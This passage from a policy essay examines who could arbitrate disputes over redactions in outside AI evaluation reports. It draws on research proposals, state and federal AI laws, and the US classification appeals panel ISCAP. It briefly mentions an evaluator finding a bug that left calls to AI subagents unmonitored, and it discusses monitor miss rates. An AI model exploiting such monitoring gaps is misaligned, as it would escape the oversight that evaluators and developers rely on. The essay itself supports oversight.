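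An exit clause would end any dispute over wording by leaving only a notice that the review took place. The developer would then face little pressure unless people had expected a report. If Apollo had announced two reports and then published only the dates of its visit, for example, people would ask why. Charnock and colleagues include a bare notice among the options for disclosure, between publishing nothing and publishing a summary, but recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The reported terms of the 2026 agreements contain no exit clause, although Anthropic's right to approve first-level reports could have a similar effect.

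### Whether readers can judge a redaction for themselves

The argument for doing without an arbiter is that developers have a reason to limit visible redactions. A reader who sees a gap alongside the evaluator's complaint that it is material and unjustified will probably suspect the developer of hiding something. The developer can foresee this, so it will release passages that are merely awkward and redact only when secrecy matters more to it than avoiding suspicion. Over several reports, readers could also compare developers. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all complained about the same company's cuts, that would be fairly strong evidence against it, and nobody would have had to show the secrets to another organisation or wait for a ruling.

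This argument has some force against large or frequent cuts. It is weaker for a single passage, because readers cannot tell a justified cut from an unjustified one. When METR calls a redaction excessive, it cannot show what was removed, and Anthropic cannot defend the redaction without revealing the same material. Readers must then decide which organisation to trust. Honest developers also come under suspicion, because removing a real security detail looks much like removing an embarrassing finding, and they might respond by inviting fewer evaluators.

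A hypothetical example shows how much readers can infer from whether an evaluator objects to a redaction. Suppose there are 200 redactions, half of them justified. A confident evaluator objects to 90 of the 100 unjustified ones. It also objects to 30 of the justified ones, because outsiders sometimes underrate a trade secret. Of its 120 objections, 90 are correct, so a reader who sees an objection should think it 75% likely that the redaction was unjustified. Of the 80 redactions it doesn't object to, only 10 are unjustified, or about 13%.

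Now suppose that the evaluator fears losing access and withholds two-thirds of its objections. It objects to 30 unjustified redactions and 10 justified ones, so its objections are still correct 75% of the time. But it now lets 160 redactions pass, and 70 of those, or 44%, are unjustified. The lack of an objection is therefore much weaker evidence that a redaction is justified.

An arbiter could improve on the 75%, because it could read the disputed passages and separate the 90 sound objections from the 30 mistaken ones. It could also order publication of passages the developer had no good reason to remove, while readers' inferences cannot get those passages published. It would do little about the 70 unjustified cuts that a fearful evaluator lets pass, since an evaluator unwilling to complain in public might also be unwilling to bring a case.

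Marked redactions and an arbiter can therefore work together. Most cuts would need only a mark and a materiality statement, and the arbiter would hear the few that an evaluator called both material and unjustified. METR can already say which of Anthropic's cuts it considers material and unjustified. To take one to an arbiter, it would need Anthropic to let the arbiter see the missing text and to promise to accept the decision.

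## Proposals and laws that would send redaction disputes to a third party

None of the reported 2026 contracts provides for an arbiter, but researchers had suggested one before the companies negotiated them. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended arbitration for disagreements over redaction. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all signed agreements with OpenAI ten months later, co-wrote the paper, though not every author endorses every claim in it. The recommendation takes up one sentence of a long paper. Later proposals and laws deal mostly with who may evaluate AI systems and what access evaluators get.

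### Arbitration in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. The developer's board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The developer could publish a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. Disagreements about redaction would go to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets standards for audits.

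Under this plan the developer might write the public text itself, whereas METR wrote its own reports and OpenAI cut passages from one of them. An evaluator that found the summary misleading could refuse to confirm that it was fair, and readers would probably notice the missing confirmation. But an arbiter would then have to decide whether to make the developer add a passage to its own document, which would be more intrusive than letting an evaluator keep a sentence in a report it wrote.

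Brundage and colleagues would also use third parties earlier in an audit. If a developer objected that a request for access was too broad or burdensome, an independent mediator would help the two sides settle the dispute quickly. If the developer refused access without adequate justification, the evaluator should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors do. The developer could contest this in arbitration.

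Before the evaluator finalized its conclusions, the developer could correct factual errors, supply missing context and reply to the preliminary findings. The evaluator would document these replies and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. If the two still disagreed, they could again go to arbitration, as long as it did not significantly delay the audit.

Arbitration over conclusions could suppress a correct finding, and it would also give a developer two attempts at removing the same paragraph. A contract could prevent the repeated attempt by requiring the arbiter of redactions to assume the finding is true and consider only whether publishing it would do too much harm.

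### Who would decide, by what test and how fast

The paper does not name an arbitrator for redaction disputes. It suggests that an audit oversight body could arbitrate disagreements about access, but no such body exists yet. Until one does, the parties would have to find someone who understands the technology and has no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but do not propose a similar rule for arbitrators.

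They also don't set a test for the arbitrator to apply. If the arbitrator must consider only whether a disputed figure, such as a monitor's miss rate, is secret and commercially valuable, the developer might well win. If the arbitrator must also consider how much readers need the figure, it could order the developer to accept a range instead. Brundage and colleagues want to protect "sensitive details about the company or their systems", which is compatible with either test.

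The paper also sets no deadline for settling any kind of dispute, though it calls for access disputes to be settled rapidly. Speed matters because changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The least demanding audits they describe typically take a few weeks. A two-month arbitration over one passage could take longer than the audit, and by the end the passage might describe a system that the developer had already replaced.

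It is also unclear whether a ruling would bind the developer. If the developer had agreed in a contract to obey the ruling, the evaluator could enforce the contract. If the ruling were only advisory, the passage could stay secret, but readers would have a neutral opinion on whether the developer had good reason to remove it. The paper does not specify whether the evaluator could publish as soon as it won or would have to wait while the developer challenged the ruling. A successful challenge could not make a published passage secret again.

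### Escalating a danger

Charnock and colleagues, writing eight months later, did not propose an arbiter of redactions. They would give the evaluator editorial control and let it publish any unresolved disagreement alongside its findings. If the disagreement was over a secret, the evaluator could publish only the fact that there was a disagreement.

Under their proposal, when an evaluator finds something dangerous, a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could write to a government body. The developer and evaluator could agree in advance on when the evaluator could do this, which body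 it would write to, and what it would still have to redact.

Escalation is meant to get a problem fixed, while a ruling on a redaction determines what the public may read about it. For example, METR found a bug at Anthropic that left calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. If managers had ignored the bug, METR might have wanted the board to intervene. The board would have needed to know how serious the bug was and why nobody had fixed it, but it would not have needed to decide whether METR could describe the bug in a report. Once the bug was fixed, there was nothing urgent to escalate, but METR and Anthropic could still have disagreed about publishing the details.

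The two jobs also suit different people. Someone who receives a warning about a danger needs enough authority to have it fixed. A senior employee of the developer may be a good choice, because that person can assign engineers to the problem the same day. The same employee would be a poor judge of whether the public should learn about the danger. An arbiter needs to be neutral but does not need power over the company's engineers.

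The two processes can also lead to opposite results. An unfixed flaw that an attacker could easily use is a strong reason to tell the board and an equally strong reason to keep the details out of a public report. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the security argument for secrecy usually becomes much weaker. An agreement could therefore require the developer to tell the arbiter when it completes a fix, so that the arbiter can reconsider the passage.

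Showing a redacted passage to the board or the government does not help investors or customers judge the company, or help other developers whose systems might have the same flaw. A developer might still argue that readers don't need the passage because one of those bodies has seen it. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed public reports partly because other companies can learn from them. They also want to protect evaluators who report serious risks to the authorities as whistleblowers, but this protection would not necessarily allow evaluators to publish their findings.

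### Separate bodies for access and findings

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most detailed division of responsibilities. An independent verification organisation is a body that a government or other authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The paper describes the institutions around these evaluators, including those that would judge disputes, as "nascent". Kalkar and colleagues worry that, without such institutions, AI companies will evaluate themselves on their own terms through evaluators who depend on their goodwill.

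Kalkar and colleagues would limit verification organisations to carrying out evaluations and give related functions to other bodies:

| Function | Body responsible |
|---|---|
| Deciding which risks and uses require verification | Legislators |
| Setting requirements for evaluations, reports and dispute resolution | Standards-setting bodies |
| Studying whether evaluation methods work | Validation institutions |
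| Certifying individual evaluators | Accredited certification bodies |
| Designating verification organisations and checking their work | A designation and oversight body |
| Choosing and paying the evaluator for each job | A fund administrator |
| Settling disputes over access to information | An arbitration authority |
| Reviewing contested findings | A panel of verification organisations that took no part in the original evaluation |
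| Deciding the legal consequences of a finding | Regulators and courts |

The arbitration authority would have the clearest powers. Before testing began, the evaluator would record what information it needed and why, and the oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, such as providing a sample of its agents' logs instead of all of them. If the developer and the evaluator could not agree, the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and its decision would be final and legally binding. Kalkar and colleagues compare this process to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers request their data.

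If the evaluator still did not get what it needed, its report would explain what it could not assess. The evaluator could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass the evaluation by withholding information. METR gave this kind of warning at OpenAI when transcripts were missing.

In a dispute over findings, the developer could fix the problem or give reasons for disagreeing, and the evaluator would then retest the system. If a technical disagreement remained, the panel would review it and give an independent opinion. Anything still unresolved would stay visible in the assessment record.

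Kalkar and colleagues don't explicitly assign redaction disputes to either body. They define the arbitration authority as a neutral party that handles grievances between evaluators and companies, which is broad enough to cover redactions. But it would work during the evaluation, and the only specific disputes they send to it are about access. The panel would work after the evaluation, when most arguments about publication arise. Its expertise is in testing, so its members could judge whether a measurement was sound but might not know how useful it would be to a competitor. As evaluators themselves, they might also want to establish generous publication rights for their own reports.

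The public would never get the full report, so there would be fewer redactions to dispute. The report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company needed to take corrective action. The arbitration authority and the panel would see only the parts relevant to their cases. The public would receive aggregate results from many evaluations and a short statement of each one's scope, overall result and limitations.

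This would protect trade secrets without negotiating over every paragraph, but it would also withhold evidence that nobody had shown to be sensitive. Under such a system, METR might not have published any of the thirty extracts of agents' reasoning that OpenAI allowed. There would still be some disputes over the short statement. For instance, an evaluator might want to list a system it could not examine, while the developer insisted that the system's existence was confidential.

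Kalkar and colleagues say companies must not be able to suppress material findings, but acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much protection proprietary information needs. Companies would be less willing to give access if they had too little protection, but could hide bad results if they had too much. An arbitration authority with the final say over publication would still need a rule for weighing these risks against each other.

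### An audit oversight board as arbiter

The standard-setting body Brundage and colleagues have in mind resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards for evaluators, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. A government would give final approval to its standards.

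A permanent board would have some advantages over an arbitrator the parties hire for one dispute. It could build up a consistent set of rulings, so that developers would know in advance which redactions it would reject. It might also have the disputed text already, in which case the developer would not have to reveal its secrets to another organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and at the third an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. But they did not consider audits at that level feasible yet, and estimated that such audits might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

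The board's main weakness as an arbiter is that the proposal gives it power over evaluators, not developers. It could punish an evaluator for carelessly publishing a trade secret, but it could not order a developer to release a passage. If a developer made an unjustified cut, the board might apply pressure indirectly by forbidding accredited evaluators to confirm that the summary was fair. This would work only if the developer needed an accredited evaluator's approval, for example because a law or a customer required it. A developer that had volunteered for the audit could publish nothing.

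An evaluator might also be reluctant to argue before a board that could withdraw its accreditation. Even if the board were fair, a small organisation might accept a doubtful redaction to avoid a reputation for being difficult. This reluctance would add to the worry about losing access that METR described after the Hugging Face investigation.

The two papers also conflict over whether one body should both write and apply the rules. Brundage and colleagues would let a standard-setting body settle redaction disputes, while one of Kalkar and colleagues' principles is that "those who set rules do not apply them". Combining the roles would make use of the body's expertise, but a body that wrote a vague rule might be too ready to defend its own reading. The body could instead define what developers may redact and let a separate arbiter apply the definition to each passage. Kalkar and colleagues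 already include dispute resolution among the subjects for standards-setting bodies.

Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to prevent capture. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members. That could make the board's standards more widely acceptable, but a developer might resist showing unredacted security details to foreign governments' appointees. Brundage and colleagues expect that a board with enforcement powers could take time to create because it would need new laws in several important jurisdictions.

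### What laws and bills provide

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed a law on designating independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and develop procedures for suspending them. The law does not require any developer to hire one, and it contains no procedure for disputes over publishing the organisations' findings.

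The California law has a redaction rule for documents about the evaluator. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It may redact this report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction in any published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was justified. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could copy the requirements to justify redactions and keep the original, which would give an arbiter a stated reason to examine and a full text to compare with the published version.

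The agency must also consider whether an evaluator can reach conclusions free from the assessed company's control. This could exclude an evaluator whose contract let a developer rewrite its findings. It does not clearly protect the right to publish, because an evaluator could reach its own conclusions after agreeing to keep them private.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. Later versions would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. A California State Assembly analysis explains that a separate bill, if passed, would have given this role to another commission, on e-safety. CalMatters lists setting standards for evaluators among the commission's powers, but not settling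 disputes over publication. The commission, which the legislature dropped, therefore wouldn't have been an arbiter, though as a specialist body it might later have taken on the job.

California's companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The table compares the two California laws with other measures on outside evaluation. For every measure except SB 813, the last column is based on published descriptions and quoted clauses, so the full texts may contain further rules on confidentiality.

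| Measure | Status | What it provides for | Procedure for publication disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Designation of verification organisations and annual reports about them | None |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | None described |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | None described |
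| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot with up to five verification organisations | None described |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Assessments of large frontier developers every six months by licensed organisations | None described |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Code for companies that sign it, 2025 | Model evaluations by independent outsiders | None described |

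Illinois has gone furthest in making outside scrutiny compulsory. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause requiring each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the law. A developer therefore could not end a dispute over publication by refusing further audits. But because the developer hires the auditor, it might be able to choose a more accommodating one the following year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but this would not remove the pressure on auditors to accommodate the developers that hire them.

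Under Connecticut's pilot, the state will approve organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may encourage companies to seek verification, but it could also make them more anxious about any published detail that the other side could quote in court.

The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators to check whether large developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Assessments would take place every six months, so a slow dispute over one report could still be unresolved when the next assessment began. Companies that sign the EU code commit to ensuring that qualified independent evaluators test their models. The clause that Charnock and colleagues cite covers who does the testing but not who would settle a dispute over the results.

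A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might make an evaluator less afraid to publish a finding that a developer disliked. But if the evaluator knowingly published a passage that the developer had marked as a trade secret, the developer could argue that this was wilful misconduct, and the evaluator would find out whether a court agreed only after publishing.

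## The US panel that rules on classification appeals

None of these proposals or laws has produced an arbiter yet, but the US government already has one for disputes over its own secrets. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can order a federal agency to release a document the agency wants to keep classified. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, an executive order created the panel in April 1995, and it first met in May 1996. It has overruled agencies, at least in part, on about three-quarters of the documents it has reviewed. But it has a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, and it refuses to hear the kind of dispute most like one between an evaluator and a developer.

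### Members, staff and votes

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees how agencies classify information, provides ISCAP's staff. Its director is the panel's executive secretary. Under ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2003-ISCAP Bylaws* (2012), six offices appoint one member each: the National Security Advisor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives, and the Defense, Justice and State departments. Members must be senior federal officials who qualify for access to classified information, and the President chooses one of them as chair. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has no permanent seat, but its director can appoint a temporary member to vote on information that the CIA classified.

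At least five members must be present for a meeting, and each has one vote. An ordinary motion passes if most of those voting support it. Overruling an agency takes a majority of everyone present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the agency. For example, if three of the six members present vote for release, two vote against and one abstains, the document stays classified.

The bylaws don't require members to stand aside when their own agency's decision is under appeal, and the CIA gains a vote when an appeal concerns its own secrets. This ensures that someone who understands the secret takes part in the discussion, though it would look improper in a court. The agency can still lose because it has only one vote.

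Much of the work happens before the members vote. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), ISCAP's staff obtain the disputed documents and prepare briefing books for the liaisons each office names to support its member. The liaisons consult specialists in their agencies and compare each document with what the government has already released. They can also invite experts to explain the documents.

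### Who may appeal, and when

Most appeals come from members of the public who have asked an agency for a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must consider whether a particular document still needs to be secret. Officials and others with authorised access to a document can also challenge its classification. Both groups must first go through the agency's procedure, including an internal appeal, but can go to ISCAP early if the agency misses a deadline.

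| | Request from the public | Challenge from an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the agency's first answer | One year | 120 days |
| Time for the agency to decide an internal appeal | 180 days | 90 days |
| Time to go to ISCAP after a final refusal or missed deadline | 60 days | 60 days |

An agency can't prevent an appeal by never answering, but someone who waits for its answer can lose the right to appeal. William Fernandes of MuckRock, a news site, filed an internal appeal with the FBI in August 2021 and wrote to ISCAP in December 2023. ISCAP (2023) rejected his case because his 60 days to appeal had started in February 2022, when the FBI's 180 days to respond ran out.

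According to the National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals*, ISCAP cannot hear appeals from refusals under the Freedom of Information Act or rule on nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act protects. It also rejects cases that are before a federal court, and appeals over information that a court or ISCAP itself has reviewed within the past two years.

### What ISCAP considers

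Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, forbids agencies from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. To enforce this rule, ISCAP has to judge whether the reason an agency gives is its real one, as anyone enforcing Amodei's similar rule for redactions would.

Agencies find it harder to justify secrecy as a record gets older. Under the order, which ISOO reproduces, historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an exemption applies. To claim one, the agency must be able to show that release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to cause one of nine listed harms, such as identifying a human source or weakening a code system. After 50 years, the standard exemptions cover only human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, though agencies can propose others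 in extraordinary cases.

ISCAP both approves these exemptions and applies them to individual documents. In 2019, it finished reviewing the declassification guides of 23 agencies and narrowed some of the exemptions in them. An agency that thinks an exemption is too narrow will therefore argue its appeal before the panel that narrowed it. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid combining these roles in AI.

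The order also accepts that, in exceptional cases, the public interest in a document can outweigh a real need for secrecy, but it refers that question to the head of the agency or a senior official there, not to ISCAP. On paper, then, ISCAP mainly decides whether a document still needs protection and does not have to decide how much the public needs the document. An arbiter who ruled on an evaluator's report in the same way would uphold every redaction of a valid trade secret, even if readers needed the redacted information to judge the report's conclusions.

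### The President and the former intelligence veto

ISCAP's rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can overturn them. If an agency loses, its head has 60 days to petition the President through the National Security Advisor, and the document stays classified until the President decides. A requester who loses has no similar petition under the bylaws.

The head of US intelligence could once override the panel. The White House's *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12958, as Amended, Classified National Security Information* (2003) let the Director of Central Intelligence block the release of information that the director owned or controlled. The director had to determine that release could damage national security and would reveal either a human source's identity or how the government used an intelligence source or method. The information then stayed classified unless the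 President reversed the decision.

The *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel Bylaws* from the years when the veto applied normally gave the director 60 days to object, or 90 on request. If the director did not object in time, the panel's ruling took effect unless an agency appealed in the ordinary way. If the director objected, the panel or one of its member agencies could petition the President within another 60 days.

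The order of December 2009 removed the veto. It also gave the CIA's permanent seat to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA now votes only on its own information. Under the veto, ISCAP or one of its members had to ask the President to release a document, which put the panel in a weak position because the President would have had to side against the head of intelligence on a question about spies. Now an intelligence agency that wants to keep the document secret has to ask the President itself.

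### An appeal about Laos

Appeal 2014-030 concerned papers at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library on US involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had withheld the papers in full. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), ISCAP declassified all of them in fiscal 2024, when they were more than sixty years old. Judging by its case number, the appeal reached ISCAP in fiscal 2014, about ten years before the ruling.

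A case like this begins with a request that identifies the papers well enough for the staff who hold them to find them. For papers of former presidents, the National Archives consults the agencies most concerned with the subject. If the Archives refuses the request and any internal appeal, the requester can write to ISCAP. The letter must not contain classified information, but this is rarely a problem because the requester usually hasn't seen the papers. ISCAP's staff check that the appeal is admissible, obtain the papers and put the case on the docket.

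The liaisons then discuss the papers. For a file on Laos in 1961, they would probably check what the government had already published about the period, since it is hard to justify withholding information that appears in an official history. The members vote to uphold the refusal, overrule all or part of it, or send the case back. If they order a release, the agency has 60 days to petition the President before ISCAP's staff post the papers online.

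The public can read the Laos papers but not ISCAP's reasons for releasing them. LLRX, a legal research site, criticizes the panel for publishing no real written opinions. According to the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions*, the panel posts only a notice when it upholds a refusal. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a release was harmless, but they have almost no basis for judging a refusal.

The panel's other rulings show that it can release a document in full, in part or not at all. ISOO's *ISCAP Releases from November 2024* (2025) lists decisions on five subjects. ISCAP released in full a CIA analysis of South Vietnam's military government after the 1963 coup and a 1978 set of papers on US policy towards Soviet national minorities. It released parts of a National Security Agency (NSA) history of codebreaking in the 1980s and parts of the 1962 papers of Robert Lovett, a former defense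 secretary. It withheld all of a 1989 cable from the National Security Advisor, Brent Scowcroft.

### How often ISCAP overrules agencies

From 1996 to fiscal 2015, ISCAP reviewed over 2,400 documents, according to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group. ISCAP released more information from over 1,800 of them (about 75%), including 694 that it released in full (about 29% of all those reviewed). The National Archives' figures through 2019 show almost the same percentages.

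| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to fiscal 2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 (29%) | About 1,100 (46%) | About 600 (25%) |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

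A partial release may disclose one more sentence of a document or nearly all of it, so the middle column covers very different results. The 29% figure is a more cautious measure of how often agencies lost outright.

These shares don't show how often agencies classify too much, because appealed documents are not a random sample. Requesters decide which refusals to contest, and most of the regular ones know the subject well. LLRX counted 1,195 pending appeals in 2024, and three researchers had filed 820 (69%) of them. *Unredacted* advises against appealing if an agency has cut only a few sentences. Agencies received 6,540 requests for declassification review in fiscal 2017, while ISCAP decided 50 appeals.

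Results also differ by requester. From 2015 to 2019, ISCAP released at least part of 70 of the 73 documents that Michael Ravnitzky had appealed (96%). For William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, it did so for 66 of 95 (69%). They may have asked for different kinds of record, or Burr may have taken on harder cases. Results vary by year too. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* notes that ISCAP fully upheld agencies on only 7% of documents in fiscal 2017. Two years later it upheld them on 47%. The panel decides so few appeals that a handful of large ones can change a year's result.

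The record shows that officials from classifying agencies will vote against one another. *Unredacted* describes other members outvoting the CIA and the Defense Department when those agencies try to withhold documents that are thirty or forty years old. In a 1998 case, defense agencies had refused to release the substance of a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson about authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. ISCAP released all of it, even though the Defense Department had a seat on the panel.

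### Why appeals take so long

ISCAP's output has fallen while its backlog has grown to several times its 2010 size.

| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Pages decided | Appeals waiting at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 1,998 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,037 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 465 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | 436 | About 1,200 |

The panel also closed 44 appeals in fiscal 2024 without a ruling, because they were inadmissible or the requester had withdrawn them. In total it closed 58 cases and received 34, so the backlog fell by 24. At that rate, clearing it would take about 50 years.

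A sharp rise in new cases caused part of the problem. ISCAP received 577 appeals in fiscal 2017, 80% more than the year before. Burr filed many appeals himself. *Unredacted* also argues that the panel's fairness attracts cases, since requesters expect a better hearing there than from the agency.

Staffing made it harder to keep up. In 2019, the National Archives listed a small staff, a limited budget and a government shutdown among the panel's difficulties. Two experienced employees, including the team leader, left that June, and the panel was also reviewing the 23 agencies' guides that year. Before the 2019 forum, ISCAP's staff asked requesters whether they still wanted a ruling, and none withdrew. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of the secure rooms where officials must read classified documents were closed.

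But the agencies cause many of the delays. LLRX found 400 appeals for which ISCAP was still waiting for an agency to send the documents, and 290 of these dated from before 2018. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) adds that more than half of the appeals pending in August 2026 were there because an agency had missed a deadline. In many cases, nobody had yet made a first decision. When the panel has to make that decision, officials from six offices do work that one agency's reviewer should have done.

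Requesters can appeal to ISCAP if an agency has not answered within a year. This right was meant to protect them, but it moved the agencies' backlog onto ISCAP's docket. A proposal in LLRX would extend the period to two years and penalise agencies that are slow to send documents. The extension would keep cases out of the panel's queue, but requesters who got no answer would wait longer before they could appeal.

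### The August 2026 reforms

On 17 August 2026, ISOO's director, Michael D. Thomas, signed a notice that changes how ISCAP handles its cases. Staff will regularly look for appeals that involve the same question, so that one ruling on a category of information can settle several. For example, if forty appeals depended on whether an old type of war plan was still sensitive, the panel could decide that question once. The change should help most when a few researchers have filed many requests on related subjects.

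The panel will also send cases back to agencies that never answered. Under the notice from ISOO (2026), an agency that missed the one-year deadline for a first decision gets another year, and one that missed the 180-day deadline for an internal appeal gets another 180 days. ISCAP has up to 30 days after its vote to notify the agency, and the extra time starts from that notification. The agency may release much of the material itself, which would leave the panel less to decide.

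A requester who had already waited several years could wait another 13 months for a first answer. The notice sets no penalty for missing the new deadline, although ISCAP's staff will track the cases. Since remanded appeals stay on the docket, the official backlog won't fall until agencies start to answer.

The notice's most ambitious part concerns precedent. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies only to "consider" ISCAP's rulings when they review other documents. In 1999, the panel's chair, Roslyn Mazer, hoped that its decisions would affect many thousands of documents beyond those it reviewed. *Unredacted* and LLRX both found that this had not happened and that agencies kept refusing to release the same kinds of information, and each refusal could then lead to another appeal.

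Agencies must now revise their classification and declassification guides to match ISCAP's rulings. The panel's staff will explain how each ruling affects the guides, require agencies to confirm that they have adopted it, and work with ISOO's inspectors to verify this. Requesters with a pending appeal can cite an earlier ruling that helps them. These instructions are firmer than "consider", although a notice may not be able to require much more than the order it implements.

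ISOO will need more inspections to enforce them. In fiscal 2024, it inspected five agencies and found faults in eight of the nine classification guides it examined. Better explanations from ISCAP would help agencies comply, because officials can't easily apply a precedent if they know only which lines of an old document the panel released. Explanations would also help developers comply with rulings on AI reports. A developer that knew only that it had lost a dispute over a monitor's miss rate would not know whether it could redact the next miss rate.

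### How similar are AI disputes?

ISCAP's members can overrule one another partly because they all work for the same government, so a State Department official who reads a CIA document isn't reading a competitor's secrets. On a similar panel of rival developers, an OpenAI employee might read details of Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic wanted to hide from competitors. Disclosure to the panel could do as much harm as publication. ISCAP is better evidence that people with inside knowledge can judge secrets fairly than that developers should judge one another's secrets.

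Officials who meet regularly may also protect each other's secrets and expect the same in return. ISCAP's record suggests that this doesn't happen routinely, but outsiders can't rule out some leniency because they never see the documents in the cases that agencies win.

The panel's authority is harder to reproduce. Agencies obey ISCAP because the President has told them to, and they cannot leave the system if they dislike a ruling. Its members and staff hold clearances that every agency recognises, and officials who leak classified information can lose their access or their jobs. No AI body has comparable clearances or powers. A developer and an evaluator have no common superior, so an arbiter's power over them would have to come from a contract or a new law.

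Even with that power, an AI arbiter might have to assess a current risk, because an evaluator's report may describe a system that the developer is still using. Most of the documents in ISCAP's published rulings, by contrast, are decades old, and time has usually reduced the danger of releasing them. The AI arbiter would also have to decide quickly, whereas a historian can still use a document about Laos after a ten-year delay.

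Evaluators also know the disputed material better than members of the public who appeal to ISCAP. An evaluator wrote the passage and can explain why it matters, while a member of the public argues for the release of a document without having read it. Insiders who challenge a classification are more like evaluators, but their challenges rarely reach ISCAP. Agencies recorded 721 formal challenges in fiscal 2017. In fiscal 2024, ISCAP received one, from someone at the NSA. ISCAP upheld the NSA's decision to classify the information but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. An arbiter for AI evaluation disputes could similarly accept that a passage contains a secret but make the developer redact only the words that reveal it.

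The closest match to an evaluator's report is a manuscript in prepublication review. People who have signed a nondisclosure agreement with an agency, such as former intelligence officers, may have to submit their writing to the agency for review before publishing it. Like an embedded evaluator, the author gained access by promising confidentiality, has written something new and wants to publish it soon. ISCAP cannot hear these disputes because Executive Order 13526 excludes manuscripts under such agreements from mandatory declassification review, and the bylaws exclude information under prepublication review from both kinds of appeal. eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* shows that the rule for public requests was still in force in June 2026, and the August notice did not change it.

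The rules do not explain the exclusion. One possible reason is that the author has already agreed to the agency's own procedure. Another is that a manuscript can mix secrets from several agencies with the author's memories and opinions, which makes it harder to review than an official document. Both points also apply to an evaluator who signs a developer's terms and then writes a report using its logs, interviews and internal documents.

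An author might get around the exclusion by waiting until the review ends and then requesting declassification of the official documents behind a deleted passage. The agency would have a year to give its first answer. If it refused, the author could appeal to ISCAP and wait in its queue, but a favorable ruling would release only the documents, not the author's deleted sentences.

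## Output checkers in secure research environments

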